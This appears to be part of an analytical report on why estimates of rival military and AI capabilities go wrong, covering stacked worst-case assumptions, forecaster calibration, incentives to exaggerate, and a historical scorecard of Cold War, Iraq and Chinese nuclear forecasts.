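| Factors multiplied | Every factor at its 90th percentile | Where that falls | True 90th percentile |
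|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times the median | 90th percentile | 1.5 times |
| 2 | 2.2 times | 96.5th | 1.7 times |
| 3 | 3.2 times | 98.7th | 1.9 times |
| 5 | 6.8 times | 99.8th | 2.4 times |
| 10 | 47 times | 99.997th | 3.4 times |

*A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) shows that, for products of this kind, the size of the effect depends on how many factors there are, how uncertain each is relative to the others, and which percentile the analyst picks. The effect is smaller if the factors tend to rise together. For example, if China got its own extreme-ultraviolet machines working, it would probably make more chips and better ones. If every pair of factors had a correlation of 0.5, the stacked figure would fall to about the 95th percentile, which is still too high but not absurdly so. The true 90th percentile would then be 4.4 times the median.

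The best-documented examples come from health regulation. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated cancer risks. The agency assumed that factories would use a new dye for 40 years, though the average dye lasted less than a third of that. It took results from the most sensitive strain of laboratory animal and counted benign tumours along with malignant ones. For one dry-cleaning fluid, choosing between two plausible values for each of three factors could change the risk estimate 35,000-fold. Most officials knew they were getting an upper bound, but few realised how many separate choices had raised it.

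Nichols and Zeckhauser also thought that uneven caution could make the public less safe, because regulators would concentrate on whichever risks their staff had exaggerated most. The same could happen with military threats. If one office stacks five margins to estimate a rival's chips and another uses a single margin for its drones, the chip threat will look about 4.7 times larger relative to the drone threat than it should. Money could then go to the wrong threat, even though both offices were careful.

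Comparing two countries gives an analyst another chance to stack worst-case assumptions. Suppose two countries are equally strong, and the analyst uses a 90th percentile estimate for the rival and a 10th percentile estimate for her own side, each with the same uncertainty as above. The rival will appear 2.2 times as strong as her own side. Counting only what an agency has confirmed leads to understatement instead. An analyst who uses the 10th percentile at each of five steps gets an estimate of about a seventh of the median, and may well believe she has been rigorous.

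### Confidence and the wording of questions

Jeffrey Friedman's study, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, is the largest test of how national security officials judge probabilities. Between 2015 and 2023 he surveyed 1,894 officials at the US National War College, the NATO Defense College, the Canadian Forces College and the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School. They each estimated how likely 30 to 40 statements were to be true, making 63,130 assessments in total. In most groups more than 90 per cent of the students took part, so the results don't come only from people who enjoy such exercises.

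The officials were overconfident at both ends of the scale. Statements they rated 90 per cent likely were true 57 per cent of the time, and those they rated 10 per cent likely were true 32 per cent of the time. If the statements had all described things a rival might possess, the officials would have overstated the threats they thought likely and understated the ones they thought unlikely.

The second figure needs some care because truly remote dangers come true much less often than ordinary survey statements. An official who puts the chance of a secret superweapon at 10 per cent may still be far too high. Judgements about the future were no better than those about the present. The overconfidence was worse in the smaller set of forecasts that Friedman scored later.

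The answers to his paired questions added up to 110 per cent on average instead of 100, and they leaned towards "true" on 244 of the 280 subjects. If both wordings share the excess equally, each answer is about 5 points too high on average. Suppose officials privately give China a 30 per cent chance of leading in AI in 2035. Asked about a Chinese lead, they would say 35. Asked whether the United States will still be ahead, they would say 75, which leaves 25 for China. The wording of the question alone would change their estimate of China's chances by 10 points.

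A lean towards "true" therefore inflates a threat only when the question asserts one. If an agency overestimates the chance that a rival has each of 20 weapons by 5 percentage points, it will count one weapon too many on average. But an agency with the same bias would be too reassuring if asked whether export controls will keep China behind. Friedman thinks the bias may arise partly because people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false. He suggests that American analysts in 2002 should have weighed every possible use of Iraq's aluminium tubes, which were for rockets, instead of concentrating on whether they were for enriching uranium.

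Switching from numbers to words did not remove the problem. When Friedman had some officials answer in words, the statements they called "almost certain" were true 68 per cent of the time. Readers also have to decide for themselves what probability a phrase means. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the Joint Chiefs told President Kennedy that the plan had a "fair chance" of success. The general who wrote the report meant that the plan's chances were not very good, but Kennedy took the phrase as encouragement.

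Friedman's survey recorded first thoughts, but the Canadian forecasts that Mandel and Barnes scored were finished work. Between 2005 and 2011, fifteen analysts covering the Middle East and Africa attached probabilities to their forecasts in internal drafts, and outside experts later checked what had happened. Of 1,514 forecasts, 94 per cent were on the right side of even odds, and the average Brier score was 0.074.

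The Canadian analysts were underconfident by an average of 7.6 points, and more so on hard questions and on subjects that mattered to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes calculated the adjustment that would have made the probabilities most accurate, which moved 75 per cent up to 90 and 25 per cent down to 10. As the table shows, an underconfident analyst makes the opposite mistakes to an overconfident one.

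| Whose judgements | Stated chance | Share that were true | If the statement describes a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials in the survey | 10 per cent | 32 per cent | Understated |
| Officials in the survey | 90 per cent | 57 per cent | Overstated |
| Canadian analysts | 25 per cent | About 10 per cent | Overstated |
| Canadian analysts | 75 per cent | About 90 per cent | Understated |

The figures for the Canadian analysts come from the fitted adjustment, so they are approximate.

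Mandel and Barnes attribute the caution to accountability, since the analysts had to defend each forecast to a manager and to officials who might act on it, while survey respondents don't have to justify their answers. Friedman similarly suggests that office procedures may check people's instincts and even overcorrect them. The Canadian analysts were most underconfident on hard questions, whereas easy questions should have produced the most underconfidence. This counts against the objection that their questions were simply easy, though one example forecast was that neither of two countries would start a war within six months. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, used 2,013 forecasts expressed in words and again found good calibration with some underconfidence. It also found no sign that easy topics explained the results.

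Both sets of evidence are a slightly imperfect match for a comparison reaching decades ahead, because the Canadian forecasts reached about a year ahead at most and the officials mostly judged present facts. In Philip Tetlock's 25-year study, the direction of the error changed with the topic, so it would be a mistake to lower every estimate of a rival on the assumption that analysts exaggerate. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, David Mandel and Tetlock warn that American agencies train analysts to beware of overconfidence but almost ignore underconfidence, and that this may just make analysts vaguer. To correct a bias, an agency has to know which way its own analysts lean and by how much.

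### Hawkish biases in groups

Psychologists have found several habits that make people more hawkish, meaning readier to favour confrontation. People tend to think less of a proposal when an opponent makes it, to see harm as deliberate when it may have been accidental, and to take bigger gambles when every option looks like a loss. One might expect a committee to catch such errors, because somebody should object.

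Joshua Kertzer, Marcus Holmes and colleagues compared hawkish biases in groups and individuals in three large experiments, reported in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022). Groups showed the biases as strongly as individuals did. Neither having a leader nor deciding as equals made a significant difference. Diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones and slightly more likely to end in disagreement.

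These biases affect policy choices and judgements of a rival's intentions more than counts of its chips, but they can still distort a long-range comparison. If Beijing offered to limit military AI, a committee might treat the offer as a trick because of who made it, and then assume in its projections that China would build as fast as it could. A committee that sees its country as about to lose a lead may also accept risks it would refuse if it saw the two countries as roughly level. The experiments don't show how often real governments do either.

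### Secrecy, demonstrations and deception

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China has a secret AI project ahead of anything public. If the project exists, she has a 60 per cent chance of seeing some trace of it within a year. If it doesn't, she still has a 5 per cent chance of seeing a misleading one. The year passes and she sees nothing. The probability that the project exists should fall to

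(0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 9.5 per cent

If China hides its AI projects so well that an analyst had only a 10 per cent chance of seeing a trace of one, a year of silence should lower her estimate of the probability that one exists only to 19 per cent. She would be foolish to conclude that there is no project, but the silence shouldn't raise her estimate either. An analyst who argues that the lack of evidence shows how good the rival's security must be is treating weak evidence against a project as evidence for it. The exception is a silence that a real project would cause, for example if a laboratory's leading researchers all stopped publishing in the same month.

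Public demonstrations mostly push estimates up, because the rival chooses what to show. A drone swarm that works one time in 20 has a 92 per cent chance of working at least once in 50 rehearsals, and the army can release the film of that success. Someone who judges from the film will think the swarm reliable. Showing the best attempt is less misleading for frontier models, since buyers can run a released model themselves and a comparison of frontiers is meant to measure the best model. It is much more misleading for diffusion, which depends on ordinary factories rather than the showcase factory that receives foreign visitors.

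Whether a rival exaggerates or hides its strength depends on what it wants. A government may exaggerate to deter an attack, or hide its strength to avoid provoking new sanctions. A single lie can also distort two estimates in opposite directions. Suppose a laboratory trained a model on 50 thousand chips, some of them smuggled, and admits to 25 thousand. An analyst who believes this will understate the laboratory's computing power by half and overstate its efficiency by a factor of two. She might then wrongly conclude that chips hardly matter.

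Analysts can also misjudge a rival by assuming that it wants what they want. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that many Americans believe China is racing towards artificial general intelligence because American companies are doing so. China's AI Plus programme does not mention general intelligence, and its latest five-year plan says only that the country will explore ways to develop it. Beijing has also not pooled its laboratories' computing power, which a state project to build general intelligence would need. However, official documents are weak evidence about secret plans, and the heads of several Chinese companies do say they want to build general intelligence. If Transformer is right, Americans who believe in this race overstate China's effort to build the most powerful system and probably understate its effort to put ordinary AI to use.

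### Budgets, elections and companies

Companies that sell AI to governments gain when officials think a rival is strong. In January 2025, the day after President Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him "America Must Win the AI War." Wang had also told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. According to Transformer, Scale won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, and the Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

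Whether Wang's claim is true depends on which spending it counts. American private investment in AI was about nine times China's in 2023, so the figure can't be right for all spending. It might be right for government spending alone, which is much harder to measure in China. A speaker with something to sell can usually find a comparison like this that sounds true, without inventing anything.

In 2017 OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch", according to Transformer's account of a New Yorker report.

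Companies benefit from different exaggerations. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China and calls export controls misguided. It would gain if officials believed that China was about to make good chips of its own, because the controls would then seem to cost American companies sales and achieve little. Anthropic wants stricter controls, so it has reason to describe China's chip industry as weak and the Chinese models that result from loose controls as dangerous. To tell which way a company's figures might be biased, a reader has to know whether the company gains from a high or a low estimate of the particular quantity.

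Transformer has a position as well. The article's writer co-wrote a paper on how technology companies use the story of a race, and Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded work at research bodies that the article credits with shaping the Biden administration's chip controls. The article discloses the funding. It shows who gained from the race story much better than it checks how far each claim was wrong.

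Government departments also have conflicting interests. An armed service asking for money benefits from portraying a rival as strong, while a department defending its own record benefits from portraying it as weak. The Commerce Secretary's remark in 2025 that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind" suited a department that runs the chip controls. In elections, a challenger gains by saying that the country has lost its lead, as politicians did with the "missile gap" around 1960, and the incumbent gains by denying it. Campaign money can also tilt the argument. "Leading the Future", a campaign fund launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour AI and to oppose policies that it says would help China gain superiority.

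Public estimates of a rival's capabilities can be exaggerated even if every analyst is honest. Suppose ten institutes make unbiased estimates of a rival's chip output, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 0.3 on the natural log scale. The highest of the ten will typically be about 60 per cent too high, and it will become the public figure if newspapers and congressional witnesses quote it. An official who wants to play the threat down can quote the lowest, which will typically be about 37 per cent too low.

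### What makes analysts underrate a rival

People who hold a rival in contempt often believe it can only copy. Chinese laboratories learn a great deal from American ones, but a copied model writes code and finds software flaws as well as an original one. Someone who discounts every Chinese success because it began with American work is measuring originality, and will underrate what China can do this year. The US National Intelligence Council's early long-range reports consistently expected China to rise more slowly than it did, though nobody has shown that contempt was the reason.

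Pride in one's own lead can have the same effect. Officials in Washington may know about unreleased American models but see Chinese models only after release. Comparing the two adds the whole Chinese release delay to their estimate of the gap. The wording of questions can make this worse, because staff officers ask whether their own plan will succeed, and people tend to say yes. Friedman suggests this helps explain why two countries can each expect to win the same war.

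Analysts who have faith in export controls treat the rules as if everyone obeyed them. Suppose China has 100 units of computing power: 40 made in its own factories, 20 imported legally, 15 smuggled in, and 25 that its companies rent in data centres abroad. An analyst who adds up domestic production and legal imports gets 60, a signed error of −0.51. The department that wrote them is poorly placed to notice the omission, because finding smuggled chips means admitting that people have evaded the rules.

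Weak testing of foreign models also makes them look worse than they are. Suppose a clumsy set-up lowers a Chinese model's success rate from 50 to 40 per cent. Its score on CAISI's scale would fall by 70 points. American models had been gaining about 57 points a month, so its estimated lag would grow by 1.2 months, a modest error compared with a lag of eight months. Missing a model altogether could cause a far larger error. If a Chinese company or army unit keeps its best system to itself, foreign testers can't test it, so it will be missing from their results.

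## How past estimates of military rivals turned out

Enough old forecasts of foreign forces are now public to show which way they erred. Most are from National Intelligence Estimates, in which the American agencies record their agreed judgement, with dissents in footnotes. Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, compared decades of these estimates with what the Soviet Union later deployed. He had worked on the CIA's estimates and later on arms control talks, so he is not a neutral judge of the disputes over them, but his numbers come from declassified documents.

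The table shows the signed error of twelve forecasts, where a positive number means the forecast was too high. For forecasts given as a range, the table uses the midpoint. Where forecasters gave only an "up to" figure, it uses that figure, which makes those forecasts look worse than a middle estimate would. The actual figures are mostly later American counts, not Soviet or Chinese records.

| Made | Forecast | Outcome | Years ahead | Signed error |
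|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 850 Soviet refuelling aircraft by 1959 | About 70 | 5 | +2.5 |
| 1954–57 | About 700 Soviet medium bombers | Over 1,400 by 1960 | 3 to 6 | −0.7 |
| 1955–57 | 700–800 Soviet heavy bombers | At most 150 | Up to 5 | +1.6 |
| 1957 | Up to 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1961 | 4 | 3.5 | +4.8 |
| 1960 | 250 Soviet medium-range missile launchers | 709 in 1964 | 4 | −1.0 |
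| 1961 (US Air Force) | Up to 1,150 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1965 | 209 | 4 | +1.7 |
| 1964 | 400–700 of the same by mid-1970 | 1,371 | 6 | −0.9 |
| 1965 | 500–1,000 of the same by mid-1975 | 1,601 | 10 | −0.8 |
| 1976 (Team B) | 500 Soviet Backfire bombers by 1984 | 235 | 8 | +0.8 |
| 1977 | Soviet oil output of 8–10 million barrels a day in 1985 | About 12 million | 8 | −0.3 |
| 1984 | 818 Chinese nuclear warheads by 1994 | About 240 | 10 | +1.2 |
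| 2020 | 400 or more Chinese warheads by 2030 | Over 600 by mid-2024 | 10 | −0.4 already |

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

The "bomber gap" was a supposed Soviet lead in heavy bombers. American analysts knew little about Soviet aircraft factories, so they based their estimates partly on what they thought the Soviet air force would need. They also expected it to buy hundreds of refuelling aircraft so that its medium bombers could reach the United States. But those bombers were meant for use in Europe and Asia, and the air force had no experience of refuelling in the air. By 1958 CIA analysts had used U-2 spy plane photographs of the factories to show that the lead was exaggerated.

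Between 1954 and early 1957, the agencies expected the first Soviet intercontinental missiles to be ready in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. Then the Soviet Union tested such a missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. The agencies changed their forecast to 1958 or 1959. CIA (1975), a history of the episode, traces the controversy to a special estimate written in those months, whose drafters thought the Soviet test programme might already be on a "crash" basis. The evidence was real, but a successful test is little help in predicting how many missiles a country will build.

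Much of the overstatement arose because the agencies projected how many missiles Moscow could deploy, and the public took the figures as how many it would deploy. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the Pentagon introduced figures for the probable outcome only in January 1960. Even these were high. Early that year the CIA expected 36 missiles by December, but there were two. According to a *National Intelligence Estimate* from the same year, since published by the State Department, even the smallest of three possible Soviet programmes would let Moscow devastate the main American cities at some point in 1961.

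The agencies' estimates also differed sharply, with Air Force intelligence giving the highest and Army and Navy intelligence giving the lowest, which were closest to correct. During a long pause in Soviet missile tests in 1958–59, the Air Force concluded that the missile worked and Moscow was already deploying it. The CIA, Army and Navy correctly concluded that it had problems. The Air Force would have gained from a larger missile budget, though its motives are hard to prove. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign, although the United States never had fewer intercontinental missiles deployed than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

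Satellite photographs improved US estimates of the Soviet long-range missile force in 1961. In a September memorandum published by the State Department, the intelligence agencies' estimates of current Soviet strength still ranged from "a few" launchers to 125. Later that month, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. The true number was four. The agencies also forecast 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, though the Air Force dissented with a forecast of 250. In October 1963 the agencies counted 105 to 120, according to another estimate in the State Department series. Once they could photograph the sites, most agencies could forecast two years ahead quite well.

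During the missile gap, the agencies overestimated the number of Soviet intercontinental missiles but underestimated the number aimed at Europe and Asia. By 1963 these errors roughly cancelled out, so their estimate of the total was about right.

### Wohlstetter's 51 forecasts

By the early 1970s, many writers on arms control held that American planners habitually exaggerated Soviet plans, built too much in response and so drove an arms race. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter tested whether planners had exaggerated. He collected all 51 long-term forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers from the defence secretaries' annual statements to Congress, from 1962 onwards, that could be checked by 1972.

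| Soviet force | Forecasts | Average of middle forecast ÷ actual | Middle forecasts that were too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles | 11 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 0.74 | 1 |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0.77 | 0 |

Only 9 of the 51 high-end forecasts exceeded the actual number. The defence secretary had said his high figures were above the highest in the intelligence estimates, so the agencies' own forecasts were probably no better.

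These ratios overstate the forecasters' accuracy. Suppose analysts can already see 900 launchers built or under construction, forecast 1,100, and the total turns out to be 1,500. They have forecast 73 per cent of the total but only a third of the new launchers, the only part they needed to forecast. When Wohlstetter corrected for this, the middle forecasts came to 33 per cent of the actual increase for intercontinental missiles and 47 per cent for submarine-launched ones.

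The National Intelligence Estimates were wrong in the same way. Garthoff attributes this to an assumption that Moscow wanted only enough missiles for "a satisfactory deterrent". A few hundred would have been enough for that, but the United States was also mainly concerned with deterrence and was building more than a thousand. In 1964 even the Air Force, usually the most alarmed, forecast no more than 900 Soviet missiles by 1970, about 470 too few.

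Wohlstetter thought the embarrassment of the missile gap had pushed officials to the opposite extreme. Observers in the press and government also took each pause in construction as a sign that the Soviet programme was levelling off, when the cause might have been winter weather or a change of model. The 51 forecasts he examined provide much less evidence than 51 independent forecasts would. They cover four kinds of weapon over one decade, and an official who assumed that Moscow would stop at a few hundred missiles would make the same mistake every year.

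*Foreign Policy* printed replies beside the article's second part, *Is There a Strategic Arms Race? (II)*. Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone said Wohlstetter was attacking a straw man, because hardly any analyst believed that the estimates were always too high. They also argued that he had counted missiles and ignored their quality. American officials had expected accurate Soviet missiles with several separately aimed warheads years before they appeared. In 1967 officials also assumed in their planning that the Soviets would put missile defences around their major cities by the early 1970s, but only Moscow got them. These overestimates had justified new American weapons. Halperin and Stone didn't dispute the counts, so Wohlstetter's finding about numbers still stands.

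Paul Nitze, a former senior Pentagon official, agreed with Wohlstetter but added an example of an overestimate. He recalled a forecast from the early 1960s that the Soviet Union would deploy some 2,000 long-range defensive interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. It had deployed fewer than 100 of the first kind and none of the second. But the United States had reacted to the forecast by putting several warheads on each missile, and Nitze thought this had helped persuade Moscow that the defences wouldn't work. The forecast may therefore have been reasonable at the time, and wrong partly because the United States acted on it.

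The columnist Joseph Alsop, who said he had invented the phrase "missile gap", later defended the alarm as insurance. By his account, about 30 per cent of the intelligence community still feared a gap in October 1960, so doing nothing was like accepting a 30 per cent chance of national destruction. But the share of analysts who feared a gap was not the probability that one existed, and Moscow would also have had to choose to attack. The argument for insurance still works at a much lower probability, but it only justifies preparing for a gap, not claiming that one existed.

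Paul C. Warnke, a former defence official, made a different objection in 1975. According to his grandson's account, *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (Warnke, 2019), he did not dispute the numbers but argued that a lead in them hardly mattered. A reader's letter in the Arms Control Association's *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate* (2019) complained that the account wrongly said Wohlstetter had called American spending insufficient.

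### Team B

By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States, which U.S. intelligence agencies had failed to foresee. Given the forecasts of the 1960s, critics of arms control reasonably suspected that the estimates still understated the Soviet threat. In 1976 the CIA's director, George Bush, let an outside panel see the agencies' secret data and write a competing estimate. The panel, known as Team B, was headed by the historian Richard Pipes. Garthoff concludes that virtually all of its criticisms of the official estimate proved wrong.

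| Team B's view in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The newest Soviet missiles were very accurate | Team B had overestimated their accuracy |
| The Soviet Union would field a mobile missile defence | It did not |
| Moscow might convert its medium-range SS-20 missiles to intercontinental range | It converted none |
| The civilian economy put no limit on the military build-up | Moscow had just cut the growth of military spending |
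| Moscow might expect, within ten years, enough superiority to challenge the West directly | By 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev was proposing deep cuts in weapons |

Team B also had no evidence that the Soviet Union was working on ways to find submarines without listening for them, and treated this lack of evidence as ominous. As the earlier arithmetic on secret projects showed, such a lack of evidence should lower an estimate slightly or leave it unchanged.

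The official estimates also tended to be too high, though less so. In every year from 1978 to 1985, even the bottom of the agencies' range for Soviet warheads was above the actual number. For ten of 17 weapon systems, the agencies predicted that initial deployment would come sooner or go faster than it did, and for only one did they predict it would be later or slower. In 1972 they expected a new heavy bomber in 1978, but it arrived in 1988.

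The agencies' most important error concerned the "window of vulnerability", a period when a Soviet surprise attack could supposedly destroy America's land-based missiles. They underestimated Soviet missile accuracy in the early 1970s, then overestimated it after Soviet tests in 1977 and 1978 went better than expected. In 1978 they thought the window would open in 1980 or 1981, but by the mid-1980s they had moved the date to the early 1990s. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), by the Russian arms specialist Pavel Podvig, concludes that the window never existed.

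The agencies also disagreed about what to compare. Around 1980 the CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, added calculations of what Soviet forces could achieve against American ones, which made the Soviet Union look less formidable. The heads of military intelligence objected that such comparisons belonged to the Pentagon, and the 1980 estimate contained two sets of conclusions. In public, officials often compared Soviet forces with American forces alone, although any war in Europe would have involved other NATO members.

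The Team B exercise is weak evidence against commissioning competing estimates in general, because its organisers chose people who already thought the official estimates understated the Soviet threat. Such a panel can find understatements but has little reason to look for overstatements. A second panel of people who thought the estimates too alarming would have made the test fairer.

### The Soviet economy and its defence burden

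From 1976 to 1983, American officials believed that Soviet military spending was growing by 4 or 5 per cent a year. CIA analysts concluded in 1982 that the true rate since 1976 had been about 2 per cent, with no growth in weapons purchases. Over seven years, the difference made the estimated level of spending about 18 per cent too high. Garthoff notes that the finding went to Congress quietly in 1983, and that officials who had warned of a "spending gap" stopped mentioning it.

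In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the share of Soviet output that went to defence, from 6–8 per cent to 11–13 per cent, mostly because it learned that Soviet weapons cost more roubles than it had thought. Its estimate of the number of tanks and missiles did not change. The revision mainly meant that Soviet arms factories were less efficient, and the country under more strain, than the CIA had believed, though some people saw it as evidence of a build-up.

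In the mid-1980s the CIA estimated that the Soviet economy was a little over half the size of the American one. Critics later argued that it was closer to a third, which would make the CIA's figure about 50 per cent too high. There is no agreed figure, because planners set Soviet prices and many Soviet goods were of poor quality. If the critics are right and the military spending figures were sound, defence took about 27 per cent of Soviet output, rather than the CIA's estimate of about 16 per cent. The CIA would then also have overestimated the Soviet Union's ability to sustain that spending.

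The CIA underestimated parts of the Soviet economy. In 1977 it forecast that oil production would soon peak and fall to 8–10 million barrels a day by 1985, but production in 1985 was still about 12 million. The agency was right, however, that overall economic growth was slowing.

### Which countries would seek the bomb

In 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975 unless efforts to stop the spread succeeded. In 1975 there were about seven, counting India, which had tested a device, and Israel, which had not admitted to having one. His warning was conditional, and most countries went on to sign the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the outcome is a poor test of his judgement.

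Nicholas Miller (2021) examined 199 judgements that intelligence agencies made between 1957 and 1966 about foreign countries' nuclear intentions. Close to 80 per cent of those that could be tested were correct. The agencies went from highly inaccurate in the late 1950s to highly accurate in the 1960s, which Miller credits to learning from early failures. Friedman, summarising the study in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, adds that the early judgements were quite overconfident.

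Because most countries never tried to build a bomb, someone who always answered "no" would also have scored well, so the improvement over time is stronger evidence of skill than the 80 per cent score. It also shows that analysts can learn to judge intentions, at least when many countries face a similar decision and some of the outcomes are known within a few years. Tetlock's forecasters, looking 25 years ahead, slightly overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons.

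### Iraq in 1991 and 2002

When the United States began bombing Iraq in January 1991, its target list included two nuclear sites. After the war, United Nations inspectors found more than 20, so the signed error was about −2.3. Iraq had been enriching uranium with electromagnets, a method the United States had abandoned in the 1940s as wasteful, and analysts had not been looking for it. In 1995 Iraq also admitted to a biological weapons programme that it had hidden from the inspectors for four years.

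In October 2002, American intelligence agencies wrote that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They thought it would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear question. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

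The Iraq estimate can be scored with a Brier score but not with signed error, which divides by the true stockpile, and that was roughly zero. If "Iraq has chemical weapons" meant a 95 per cent chance, the agencies scored 0.90, close to the worst possible score of 1. Had they said 70 per cent, they would have scored 0.49.

Friedman cites the political scientist Robert Jervis's study of the Iraq case to argue that a reasonable judgement can turn out wrong. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, lied to inspectors and then kept them out for four years. Jervis thought the evidence pointed towards weapons, though not as firmly as the agencies claimed. On this account, the worst-case bias of 2002 was the agencies' excessive certainty. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the shock of 1991 had made analysts afraid of underestimating Iraq again.

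### Chinese missiles and warheads

Past American forecasts of China's nuclear forces were mostly too high. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that China might test a long-range missile that year. According to Halperin and Stone, the expected date kept slipping, and in 1974 a later defence secretary, James Schlesinger, forecast 20 to 30 intercontinental missiles before the end of the decade. China did not put its first two missiles able to reach the whole United States into silos until 1981.

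In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency forecast that China would have 818 warheads in 1994 (see table), about 3.4 times the number it had that year. Outside government, Phillip Karber of Georgetown University suggested in 2011 that China's military tunnels might hide as many as 3,000 warheads. Most specialists thought China had about 240, and no evidence has since emerged to support the higher figure.

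A later forecast erred in the opposite direction by underestimating the growth of China's nuclear arsenal. In 2020 the Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 200s and expected it to at least double within ten years. In 2021 researchers found some 300 new missile silos in commercial satellite photographs. That year the Pentagon raised its forecast to as many as 700 deliverable warheads by 2027 and at least 1,000 by 2030. It estimated that China had more than 600 by mid-2024. The 2020 forecast of "at least double" was technically correct, but anyone who planned for 400 warheads in 2030 would have planned for too few. Independent researchers had put the 2020 stockpile at about 320, so part of the error may have come from a low starting figure.

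The forecasts made since 2021 look better, but it is too early to judge them. In its December 2025 report, the Pentagon said China's nuclear stockpile had stayed in the low 600s through 2024 as production slowed, but it still expected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. China would have to add about 70 a year to get there, compared with about 100 a year between 2020 and 2024. The Pentagon also supplies most of the figures used to judge its forecasts, so a mistake in how it counts warheads would affect both the forecasts and the figures they are checked against.

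Swaine argues in *Threat Inflation and the Chinese Military* (2022) that many American assessments describe China in alarmist, worst-case terms, and that this may provoke the hostility they warn of. Much of his criticism is about how they describe Beijing's intentions, so China's growing warhead count doesn't refute him. China could be building warheads faster than Washington expected and still want only to deter an attack. But the growing count does weaken any claim that American officials always exaggerate Chinese capabilities.

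### Did errors reverse after a failure?

In three cases, US intelligence agencies erred in one direction and then the other. They overestimated Soviet intercontinental missiles until 1961 and then underestimated them for most of a decade. They underestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles and then overestimated it. They missed most of Iraq's nuclear programme, and a decade later they described one that didn't exist.

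However, an estimate can only be too high or too low, so about half of the errors that follow a failure would be in the opposite direction by chance. Some corrections were also accurate. In March 1963, after three years of low forecasts, the agencies expected 700 to 750 Soviet medium-range launchers, and the number peaked at 709. Judgements about the spread of nuclear weapons also improved with practice. Analysts seem more likely to overcorrect when they can't check the facts directly, as in Iraq after the inspectors left in 1998, than when they can count launchers by satellite.

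The overstatements in the scorecard are also larger, averaging a factor of about eight, compared with about two for the understatements. Most of the large overstatements concerned weapons that the rival had hardly begun to deploy, so a wrong guess about production could be off by a large factor. The understated forces were mostly in production already, and nobody forecast fewer missiles than analysts had observed, which limited the error. This fits a sequence that Halperin and Stone described, in which American analysts were slow to believe that the Soviet Union could invent a weapon, then too quick to assume that it could mass-produce the weapon, and later surprised at how long production went on.

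Satellites could show how many missiles Moscow had, but a ten-year forecast also depended on how many it wanted. Around 1960, the U.S. Air Force assumed that Moscow wanted superiority and forecast too many missiles. A few years later, the other U.S. agencies assumed that Moscow wanted a modest deterrent and forecast too few.

Direct judgements of intentions have also erred in both directions. Around 1950 the agencies repeatedly warned that Moscow might soon choose war, and they kept placing the date of greatest danger about two years ahead. In September 1962 they judged that Moscow probably would not put long-range missiles in Cuba, although it was already doing so. They watched Soviet troops gather near Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1979 but couldn't say whether the troops would invade.

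### Famous cases and ordinary ones

People remember the missile gap and Iraq because the estimates were badly wrong and had serious consequences. Suppose an unbiased agency makes 200 forecasts, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the natural log scale. Half of the forecasts will be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. The ten worst will be off by a factor of about 2.7 or more, and a historian who wrote only about those ten would make the agency look unreliable. Such a list may also include too many overestimates, because a false alarm that leads to a larger budget leaves more records than a reassuring forecast that nobody acted on.

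In *Estimative Intelligence*, a study of the estimating process, Ford judges that many estimates were accurate and influential, while others were wrong, too vague to use, or right but ignored. The CIA reviewed its own strategic forecasts in 1976 and 1989, and Garthoff takes his figures for the overestimates of the 1970s and 1980s from the 1989 review. Reviews like these, and Miller's, are better evidence than any list of scandals because they score a whole series of judgements. Wohlstetter also scored a whole series, but his begins in 1962, just after the missile gap ended.

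Garthoff also lists lesser errors from the 1950s that never became public issues. The agencies underestimated Soviet military spending, medium bombers, uranium production and, early in the decade, troop numbers. They overestimated submarines, aircraft carriers, all-weather fighters and, later in the decade, troop numbers.

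## How past forecasts of rivals in computing and AI turned out

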